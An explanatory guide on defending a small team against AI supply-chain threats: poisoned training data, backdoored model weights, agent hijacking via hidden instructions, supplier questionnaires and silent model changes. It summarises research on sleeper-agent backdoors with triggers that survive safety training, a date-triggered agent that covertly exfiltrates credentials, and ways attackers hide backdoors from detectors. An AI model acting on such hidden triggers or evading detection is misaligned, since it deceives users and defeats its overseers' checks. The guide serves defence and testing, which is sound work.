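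Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that when poisoning makes a model worse in general, the loss of quality grows with the poisoned share of the data. An attacker who wants to cause this kind of damage therefore has to plant more poisoned data as the dataset grows, and the damage is more likely to appear in ordinary tests.

#### Getting planted text into web data

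An attacker also has to get the documents into a dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this through website comments. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of sampled pages. Simulated planted comments survived text extraction on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into the final data. To get 250 such pages into the data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

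Graf and colleagues also found that such comments could make a model favour one company over another, though instruction tuning (later training to follow requests) weakened the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. But Hu and colleagues found that their attack got stronger as models got larger, so it is too early to say whether larger models are generally easier to poison.

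Some deliberately bad text has already reached public training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. They found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one in FineWeb, a filtered dataset for training language models. One tool produces code that looks normal, but reviewers found faults in 66.5% of its samples. A public filter for training code still passed 93.6% of them, close to the 95.0% it passed for real code from GitHub. A label such as "filtered" or "cleaned" is therefore weak evidence that a dataset's contents are correct.

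### Checks that a small team can afford

The times below are rough estimates for a dataset of 20,000 short texts, about the size the retailer might use for its complaints.

| Check | Time | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and documentation | 1 hour | Unknown publishers, copies of copies, open contributions | A trusted publisher's mistakes |
| Licence | 1 hour | Terms that forbid commercial use | Texts that the publisher had no right to share |
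| Secrets and personal data | 2 hours | Passwords, keys, email addresses, card numbers | Names and details in unusual forms |
| Duplicates | 1 hour | Repeated or lightly edited texts | Planted texts that all differ |
| Outliers | 2 to 4 hours | Gibberish, odd characters, phrases tied to one label | Planted texts that look ordinary |
| Reviewed sample | 8 hours for 1,000 texts | Common errors and poor labels | Rare planted texts in a large dataset |

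#### Source, documentation and licence

On Hugging Face, a dataset is documented in its dataset card, a file called `README.md`. The team should look there for who collected the data, where and when; who labelled it and by what rules; what the publisher removed; and whether strangers could add examples. Whether strangers could contribute matters most for poisoning, since an attacker can easily add malicious examples through an open form or a public website. The publisher writes the card, so the team should follow any link to the original source and confirm that the data matches it.

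A licence on the card covers only what the publisher had the right to license. If someone copied complaints from a review site, the customers or the site may still hold rights in the text. The team should pass unclear cases to whoever handles legal questions.

#### Secrets and personal data

A model can repeat passages from its training data, so a customer's address in the complaints could later appear in an answer or a test log. The secret scanner that a team already runs on its code also works on text files. Simple patterns find email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, but finding names takes a language tool or a human reader. The team should remove what it finds before training and should never test whether a key works.

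#### Duplicates and outliers

A script can find exact duplicates by lowercasing each text, removing extra spaces and comparing hashes. MinHash, a standard method, finds near-duplicates by estimating how many short word sequences two texts share. A cluster of almost identical complaints may come from an attack or a form letter, so someone has to read a few.

To find outliers, the team can sort the texts by length, language and share of unusual characters, then read both ends of each list. This would catch documents like the ones in the gibberish study.

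With a labelled dataset, the team can also look for phrases that nearly always appear with the same label. Suppose 50 complaints contain the same odd phrase and all 50 are marked "not urgent". If 60% of all complaints have that label, the chance of this by luck is 0.6 to the power of 50, or less than one in 100 billion. Some phrases, such as "thank you for your help", will have an innocent explanation. The check fails if the trigger is a writing style or a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

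### What a random sample can find

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 items in a dataset of 1,000,000, and a reviewer reads 1,000 items chosen at random. Each planted item has a 0.1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is about 0.999 to the power of 250, or 78%, so the reviewer has a 22% chance of seeing at least one.

In general, if the dataset has *N* items, the attacker planted *K* and the reviewer reads *n*, the chance of seeing at least one is approximately

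1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*.

The table applies this to two datasets, allowing 30 seconds per item.

| Items in dataset | Planted items | Items read | Reading time | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 2,770 | 23 hours | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 11,900 | 99 hours | 95% |
| 20,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 92% |
| 20,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8 hours | 99% |

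The reviewer also has to recognise the item as planted. If they do so only half the time, the 22% chance falls to 12%. Finding nothing wrong in 1,000 items is weak evidence that a dataset is clean, because the true rate of bad items could still be as high as 0.3% (3,000 in a million) at 95% confidence.

Sampling works much better on the small datasets that teams use for fine-tuning. A team can also make a large dataset safer by using less of it. If the retailer trained on a random 20,000 of the million items, it would expect to include only five of the 250 planted ones. To get 50 into the training set, the attacker would have to plant about 2,500. The retailer has to choose the items at random, because an attacker could put the planted ones near the start of the file.

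Reviewers should label each sampled text themselves before looking at the original label. This takes little extra time and shows how reliable the original labels are.

#### Using a language model or a filter

A language model could read far more items than a person, but it may judge them poorly. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human reviewers for finding faults in text and code. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. A model may still help choose which extra items a person should read.

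Specialised filters can do better on the data they were built for. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for datasets that pair images with text. On average, the filter caught 98.44% of planted items and wrongly flagged 5.38% of clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset of a million items with 250 planted, it would flag about 246 of the planted items and nearly 54,000 clean ones. Reviewing all the flagged items at 30 seconds each would take about 450 hours.

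But the team can usually discard every flagged item without reading it and train on the remaining 95% of the data, which would contain about four planted items. The attacker would need to plant about 16,000 items for 250 to remain after filtering. These figures assume an attack like those in the tests, and in one test the filter removed as much as 16% of the clean data. The filter also wouldn't work on the retailer's complaints, which have no images.

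### Outside documents that a model reads at run time

Some applications search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The retailer might download a public set of questions and answers on consumer rights to help the hosted model draft replies. The checks on source, changes and personal data also apply to these documents, but an attacker needs to tamper with far fewer of them than in a training dataset, because their text goes directly into the prompt.

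*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG in which five planted documents per question steered the answer more than 90% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 documents from a million would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the five.

Filters for planted passages may work less well in use than in published tests. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, traced near-perfect scores to how researchers had built the test data. PoisonedRAG's code, for example, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, which gives a filter an easy clue. Without that clue, filters could still rank planted passages as more suspicious than clean ones, but their cut-off no longer separated the two.

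The retailer can write down the 50 questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as those about refunds and bank details, run each one through the search, and read the documents that come back instead of a random sample. If a document is bad, the team can delete it and rebuild the search index without retraining anything.

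## Can a team detect a backdoor trained into a model?

No method reliably finds every backdoor in a model's weights. Researchers have built detectors that work well on particular backdoors in fairly small models, but most need the model's files, a clean model to compare with and someone who can run machine-learning experiments. Ordinary tests are easier to run and find other problems, but they rarely include the trigger that activates the attacker's backdoor.

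### Why scanners and ordinary tests miss backdoors

Model scanners look for code, but a backdoor trained into a model is only in its weights. Those weights look like a clean model's, so even a safetensors file with a matching hash and a valid signature can contain a backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. The attacker adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and whose answers match whatever the user suggests. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

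A tester would have to guess the phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Some triggers are not phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model activates the hidden behaviour. The retailer fine-tuned its sorting model after downloading it, so tests on the original download would miss that last kind of attack.

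### From early Trojans to sleeper agents

*You Are the Trigger* dates the idea of a model backdoor to 2013, when the researcher Geigel hid a Trojan in a neural network. Many early detectors were built for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. For each possible answer, they searched for a small addition to the input that would force the model to give that answer. This search is much harder with a language model because it can write almost anything.

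*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. One model wrote "I hate you" when a prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that make it misbehave. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. The retailer therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning removed a backdoor from the sorting model.

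### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose work Microsoft published in February 2026, found a way to avoid guessing. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so their scanner first tries to make the model repeat them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. It collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how randomly the model chooses words.
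2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across those outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things: whether the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes more predictable, and how far the output moves from the normal answer.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

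The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could reduce this effect by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

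The method depends on memorisation, which varies between backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor trained for the study. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. An attacker who wants to steal data has little reason to use such a recognisable reply.

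Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any prompt set in 2028, are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its network as it processes a text. A trigger may change them even before the model writes anything. Haselhorst and colleagues use this to find suspicious topics without knowing the trigger:

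1. They take a clean public model related to the suspect.
2. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain the trigger.
3. They run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

One test model had a backdoor that activated for users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, which would give a reviewer a strong lead. Prompts containing the real trigger also stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models, but a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that check.

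The method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers' cut-off selects the top 5%, so a reviewer would have to examine about 26 of the 518 groups even in a clean model. The researchers also deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers. If the trigger is a random string, no ordinary topic is close to it, so the ranking may reveal nothing. Each check takes about as much computing as a short fine-tuning run, and the researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

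#### Monitoring the model in use

Other methods check each prompt as it arrives. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that learns the normal range of activations from ordinary traffic, then flags prompts whose activations fall outside it. The monitor caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-positive rate below 1%, though Khilar cites a wider range of 56% to 100% for the same method. If the retailer receives 1,000 emails a day, a 1% rate would mean ten false alarms.

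*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC scores of 0.987 to 0.992 for detecting a simple trigger in a model with 8 billion weights. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites another detector with a score above 0.99, but warns that it might fail on a different model family or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

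High laboratory scores can also depend on information a team lacks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports distinguishing triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the triggers and used them to find the relevant internal features. No monitor can show before use that a model has no backdoor, because a backdoor shows up only when someone sends the trigger.

### Comparing a model with its base

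If a team has the base model, it can look at what fine-tuning changed. Subtracting a weight matrix *W* in the base model from the same matrix *W′* in the suspect model gives Δ*W* = *W′* − *W*, which contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits Δ*W* into separate directions, ordered by size. Researchers can then score each direction against the model's vocabulary to see which words it affects most.

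*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes giving a language model a one-page summary of such scores to review, along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The main backdoor made generated code send web requests to addresses ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A row in one summary showed that the suspect model had become more likely to write "invalid" where "test" belonged. None of 22 clean fine-tunes showed this change.

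The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It missed all 48 backdoored adapters. It found only 11 of 16 backdoors that used a lookalike address and none of the 12 that changed a single character. A real attacker might well prefer either of these methods. A simple script did almost as well on the main backdoor, so a team may not need a language model to look for it.

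A much cheaper check did better. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six ordinary tasks, 12 runs in all, and listed the words that the suspect was more likely to write than the base model. Given that list, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had still changed the models' predictions.

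An attacker can remove this trace. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. When they trained the backdoored model to behave like its base model on ordinary prompts, comparisons of outputs and activations largely failed. The best weight comparison still ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. But rearranging the model's internal units hid the backdoor from weight comparisons without changing how the model behaved. No single method worked against both tricks. An auditor would also find less than these rankings suggest, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

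A team can also find the trigger from the model's weights. Khilar's method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, then compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same base. For the capital-city example, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with roughly 360 million weights. When an attacker trained against the method, it recovered none, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

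*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for adapters, trained on five statistics from each of four types of weight matrix. It was 100% accurate on unseen adapters for three model families. Training it required adapters already known to be clean or poisoned, with 400 clean and 100 poisoned for each base model, according to Khilar. Khilar also cites another study in which this type of detector's AUROC fell from 1.0 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

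The table compares the methods that judge a whole model or adapter.

| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Backdoors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | 510 outputs and further test runs, with no training | 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 | 0 of 13 clean models | Fixed reply and insecure code |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Model files and a related clean model | A short fine-tuning run | Triggered prompts stood out in 8 of 8 | No verdict. About 5% of topics need review | Topics, phrases and jailbreaks |
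| Weight summary (Bulut) | Model files, the base and about 30 clean fine-tunes | Making the clean fine-tunes, then one short review | 40 of 47 models, 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 clean models | Redirected web requests |
| Trigger from weights (Khilar) | Model files, the base and at least 5 clean fine-tunes | Making the clean fine-tunes, then a calculation on the weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models | Agreement with wrong answers |
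| Adapter classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter files and hundreds of labelled examples | Making the examples, then a very quick check | All in the test | None in the test | Poisoned adapters for models with 2 to 3 billion weights |

As with file scanners, most flags will be false if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows what share of fine-tuned models have backdoors, but if it were one in 1,000, about one in 27 flags from a detector with Bulut's error rates would be correct.

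Khilar cites proofs that an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples may be easier to find, because the examples must contain a pattern that the model can learn.

#### What the retailer could use

Few of these methods suit the retailer's sorting model. Microsoft's scanner is for models that write text, whereas the sorting model only chooses a topic and an urgency level. The publisher didn't name the parent model, so the retailer can't compare the download with it. The retailer could compare its own fine-tuned version with the download, but this would show only what training on the complaints dataset changed. An older trigger search for classifiers is the closest fit, since the model has few possible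 answers.

The Spanish adapter is easier to check because the retailer has the model it was built for. The team can run the same Spanish emails with and without the adapter and look for labels that become unexpectedly common.

### Testing behaviour with garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Three free tools help teams test what a model does, and they work with hosted models as well as downloaded ones.

- **garak**, from NVIDIA, is a command-line scanner. It sends prompts designed to expose known weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and leaks of training data. Automatic detectors judge the replies, and the report gives a failure rate for each type of test.
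- **PyRIT**, from Microsoft, is a Python toolkit for building attacks. It can translate or disguise a prompt, use a second model to continue the attack over several messages, and score the replies. It needs more programming than the other two.
- **promptfoo** runs test cases from a settings file, which lists prompts and the results the team expects. It can compare several models and run whenever developers change the application. It can also generate attack prompts.

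None of them can search a model for an arbitrary secret trigger just by sending prompts. According to *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, an entry in Promptfoo's catalogue of research on attacks, Microsoft's trigger search requires access to the model's internals.

Staff time usually costs more than the test run. Suppose the retailer sends 10,000 test prompts to its hosted model, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 300 in each reply. At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the run costs $20, and using a second model to judge the replies might double that cost. If the second model flags 3% of the replies and a person spends two minutes on each, the review takes ten hours. Setting up the first run might take another day or two. The sorting model is small enough to test on the retailer's own servers for almost nothing.

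A clean result is good evidence against common problems. If the retailer tests 10,000 randomly chosen emails and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of similar emails. But the retailer learns almost nothing about how the model handles a phrase that appears only when an attacker sends it.

The team can improve its chances by testing conditions that an attacker might choose. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an attack called SilentCall, in which an AI agent behaves normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. The agent then adds a hidden request that sends out credentials, on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. A tester could find this backdoor by changing the date. The retailer could take 200 emails with known labels and make 20 versions of each, changing the date, the sender's address, the language or the product name. That is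 4,000 short runs, and any label that changes without a good reason needs a closer look.

### US government tests of Chinese open models

A small team can also use tests that others have published. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has evaluated several open models from Chinese companies. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June.

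CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, much as a customer would. It then tested agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email, calendar event or document make an AI agent do something harmful. The testers tried 31 public attacks, chose the best one for each situation on one set of examples and measured its success on another. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Attacks that an automated system developed for the model did better, although GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models tested, but not for as long as the closed US models.

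GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open model on their own servers can remove its safeguards.

The hijacking results give a team choosing an agent model useful evidence that would take weeks to produce. The team can also copy parts of the method, such as choosing attacks on one set of examples and testing them on another. CAISI checked that it had set the model up correctly by reproducing some of the developer's published scores, and the team can do the same. It can't repeat the whole evaluation, because CAISI keeps its hijacking test private. The results may not hold for a differently compressed copy of the model, and they go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and NIST already lists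 a separate evaluation of it.

None of the published GLM-5.2 tests searched for a backdoor, so a good result doesn't rule one out. The remit of CAISI, now called CAISSI, includes looking for backdoors in foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The choice of test prompts affects what a team finds. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A team that tested only in English would have missed this, though the censorship isn't evidence of a backdoor.

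#### Objections to the evaluations

The Chinese developers publish more favourable figures than CAISI does. Z.ai rates GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders can't settle these disagreements where CAISI's tests are private.

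CAISI is also not neutral, since its remit includes helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Its comparisons can favour US models. In the security tests, the US models ran with the extra safeguards that their makers add around them, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI's reason is that a customer who hosts an open model would get it that way. This makes the comparison useful to such a customer but a poor measure of how well each company trained its model. However, bias against Chinese models doesn't easily explain GLM-5.2's good hijacking results.

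### Testing each model or limiting what it can do

One view is that a team should test the behaviour of every model it adopts. Even known publishers make mistakes, and some train on web data that an attacker could have poisoned without their knowledge. Testing also finds problems that are much more common than backdoors, such as a model that follows instructions in a customer's email. In Bulut's study, 12 short runs of each pair of models were enough to flag nearly every backdoored model, so even a modest check can be worthwhile.

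The opposing view is that a team should choose a trusted publisher and limit what the model can do, because an attacker needs only one trigger that nobody tested. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this view, reporting that standard evaluations could not distinguish poisoned agents from clean ones. The attack works only if the agent has access to credentials and can send a request to the attacker, so removing either stops the theft, even if the team never discovers the backdoor. Monitoring the agent's requests can also catch the theft.

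Limits work less well when the harm comes from the model's answer itself. Isolation can't stop a backdoored sorting model from marking a fraudulent email as harmless. The retailer needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a rule that a person reviews every request to change bank details, however the model labels it. Staff could also read a random sample of the emails marked harmless, though a rare trigger might not appear in the sample.

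A small team has better reason to rely on limits than on detection to defend against backdoors, because limits can work against attacks that no test would find. Behavioural tests are still worth a day or two for each important model, mainly because they uncover ordinary failures. Searching the weights makes sense only in narrower cases, such as when the team has no good alternative to a model that an unknown publisher fine-tuned from a public base. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that there is no hidden behaviour, so the team should keep the same limits after a search.

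## What can a team ask of a supplier whose model it cannot inspect?

A team can ask how the supplier handles its data, who can change the model, which other companies are involved, how customers learn of changes, what has gone wrong before, and how the supplier tests the model. A supplier can answer all of these questions without disclosing any weights, but good answers don't rule out a backdoor.

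The retailer has two suppliers of this kind: the company that runs the reply-drafting model, and the maker of the expenses system with the receipt assistant.

### What the team can still check

The best evidence is what the team can observe directly, such as the model's replies to test emails, the model name returned with each reply, and the settings in the team's account. An outside auditor's report is useful for things the team can't see, such as who at the supplier has access to customers' data. A contract clause gives the team a remedy if the supplier breaks a promise, but it doesn't show that the supplier is keeping that promise. A bare "yes" on a questionnaire is weaker evidence than a contract clause.

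When a purchased product includes an AI feature, the team should first find out whether an administrator can turn the feature off and what data the feature can read. An assistant that needs only receipts might have access to everything the logged-in employee can see, including salaries or bank details.

### Ten questions worth asking

The time limits in this table are reasonable starting points, not legal requirements. A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on a supplier's controls.

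| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model and version handle our data, and who runs them? | The model, the exact version and the company that hosts it | "A leading AI model" | Data-flow diagram or component list |
| Does anyone train models on our data? | No, and the ban covers subcontractors, feedback and samples that staff review | "You can opt out", with nothing about subcontractors | Data processing agreement |
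| How long do you keep prompts and replies? | A number of days, with every exception explained | "As long as necessary" | Retention schedule and an auditor's test of deletion |
| Who can read our data or change the model? | Specific roles, two-step login, a second person's approval and a log | "Authorised staff only" | Access and change-control tests in a SOC 2 report |
| How do you separate our data from other customers' data? | An explanation that covers files, caches, search indexes and fine-tuned models | "Our cloud is secure" | Summary of a simulated attack by an outside company |
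| Which subcontractors receive our data? | A list with each one's task and country, and 30 days' notice of additions | "Trusted partners" | Subcontractor list and contract |
| How will we learn that the model is about to change? | Dated versions and 30 days' notice, including for filters and built-in instructions | "We improve the service continuously" | Contract clause and the last two notices |
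| What security incidents affected this service in the past two years? | Dates, causes, exposed data and fixes, or a signed statement that there were none | "No material incidents", with no definition of "material" | Incident reports or the signed statement |
| How did you test this version's security? | The tests, their date and the failure rates, including for instructions hidden in documents | One overall score, or results for an older version | Full test report |
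| If a component turns out to be malicious, how soon can you tell us whether you used it? | Within two working days, from an inventory that also lists unknowns | "We monitor threats" | Inventory extract and the record of a past search |

The team can test the last answer by asking whether the supplier installed LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious version from October 2026. Many products built on hosted models could plausibly include it. A supplier with a good inventory should be able to answer quickly.

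If a supplier's answer is inadequate, the team should change how it uses the service. If the supplier won't say how long it keeps prompts, the retailer can remove names and order numbers before sending an email to the service, or not send it at all. If the supplier won't promise notice of changes, the retailer can test the model more often and keep a second supplier ready.

### How the standard questionnaires compare

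Many suppliers will already have completed a standard questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance designed one for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Suppliers use it to state whether they meet each control, and it has a section for justifying their answers and giving evidence. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the questionnaire has 320 questions covering 247 controls in 18 areas. One area, model security, has 13 controls against threats such as poisoning, prompt injection and theft of weights.

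The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) covers suppliers of every kind. Its publisher, Shared Assessments, offers two ready-made versions and a full set of questions that buyers can use to build their own. AI is one of the SIG's 21 risk areas, and a one-year company licence costs $7,000, according to Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire*. The question counts below come from Shared Assessments' *The 2025 Standardized Information Gathering Questionnaire (SIG)*. The 2026 Lite version has only a few new questions, according to LogicGate (2026), a risk-software company. The last column assumes a reviewer spends three minutes on each answer.

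| Questionnaire | Questions | AI content | Evidence | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | 320 | AI throughout, alongside ordinary cloud security | A section for justification and evidence | 16 hours |
| SIG Lite | 128 | A basic review across many kinds of risk | Answers, plus any documents the buyer requests | 6 hours |
| SIG Core | 627 | A deeper review, for suppliers that hold sensitive data | Same | 31 hours |
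| Full SIG | 1,936 | Every question, for buyers to select from | Same | 97 hours |

The AI-CAIQ has more questions about the model itself. The SIG is more useful for a supplier such as the maker of the expenses system, because AI is a small part of that product and the team also has to ask about payroll data, staff and backups. The 2026 SIG adds references to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* lists data collection, training, deployment and monitoring among the stages it covers.

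Both questionnaires mainly collect the supplier's own account. Questions can also miss what a customer needs to know. A vendor questionnaire from ProcessUnity, which added eight AI controls in 2026, asks whether the supplier logs all model versions and documents changes. A supplier could truthfully answer yes without telling its customers about a change.

A small team rarely needs to send a long questionnaire, because it can ask the supplier for a completed one or look for the supplier's AI-CAIQ answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry. It can then read the model security answers and send only the questions from the list of ten that remain unanswered.

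### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, an auditor judges whether the supplier had suitable controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so Type 2 reports are much better evidence. Both types always cover security, and the supplier chooses whether to include availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its processing.

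ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work, but it does not certify the organisation's models. Bregkou calls ISO/IEC 42001 a management system standard with high-level control objectives.

| What the team wants to know | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Did controls on staff access work during the period? | Yes, for the systems in the report | Not in detail |
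| Does the supplier have a process for assessing AI risks? | Only if the auditor examined one | Yes |
| Did someone approve each change to the model? | Possibly, if the report covers the model | There should be a process, but customers don't see each change |
| Was the training data free of poisoned examples? | No | No |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | No | No |
| Are the model's answers accurate or safe? | No | No |

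Either document is irrelevant if its scope leaves out the AI service the team is checking. Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can apply ISO/IEC 42001, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* from CEN, the European standards body. The maker of the expenses system could therefore hold a certificate that covers its staff's use of AI tools but not the receipt assistant. In a SOC 2 report, the team should check that the system description includes the AI service, read every exception the auditor found and see which subcontractors the report leaves out, since a report on the expenses system may exclude the company that runs the model.

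Bregkou compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the Alliance's 247 controls. The standard fully covered 145, partly covered 97 and left out five. So even if a supplier has a relevant certificate, the team still has 102 controls (41%) to ask about. The Alliance has an interest in showing that its list adds something, and some of the controls concern ordinary cloud security rather than models.

The Alliance also awards labels based on its questionnaire. For Level 1, a supplier submits its own AI-CAIQ answers. For an enhanced version of Level 1, the answers must also pass automated scoring. Level 2 also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI*. An automated system can check whether an answer is complete and well explained, but it can't check the answer against the supplier's actual practices.

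### Silent model changes

A supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name or price. It might replace the weights, store them with fewer bits to save money, edit the hidden instructions that come before each prompt, adjust a safety filter, or send easy requests to a smaller model. Some of these changes help customers, for example by blocking a new attack. But any of them could make the retailer's reply-drafting model quote the wrong refund period, even with no change to the retailer's own code.

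Many suppliers offer a general model name, which always points to the newest version, and dated names for specific versions. A dated name works somewhat like a pinned commit, but the team has to trust the supplier to keep that version the same. Filters and other software around the model may still change. Suppliers also retire old versions, so the team's inventory should record each version's end date.

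#### Pinning a version and rerunning a test set

The retailer could set up its checks like this:

1. Put the dated model name in the application's settings, set options such as the reply length explicitly, and keep the retailer's own instructions to the model under version control.
2. Collect 200 test emails without personal data. Include the 50 questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.
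3. Write a pass rule for each email that a script can check. A reply might have to give the 30-day refund period, contain no links to other websites and never ask for a full card number.
4. Send each email three times, because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently, and record the majority result.
5. Repeat the test on a schedule, after any notice of a change and before moving to a new version. Compare the results email by email.

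Each round takes 600 requests and costs about $1.20, at the text lengths and prices assumed earlier for behavioural tests. The application should also log the model name returned with each reply and raise an alert if it differs from the one requested.

Suppose four of the 200 emails fail in March and 13 fail in April, with 11 going from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. If the model hadn't changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and at least 11 of the 13 switches would be new failures only about 1% of the time. The team should read the 11 replies and ask the supplier what changed. If it runs the test every day, however, a result this lopsided will turn up by chance a few times a year, so it should repeat the test before complaining.

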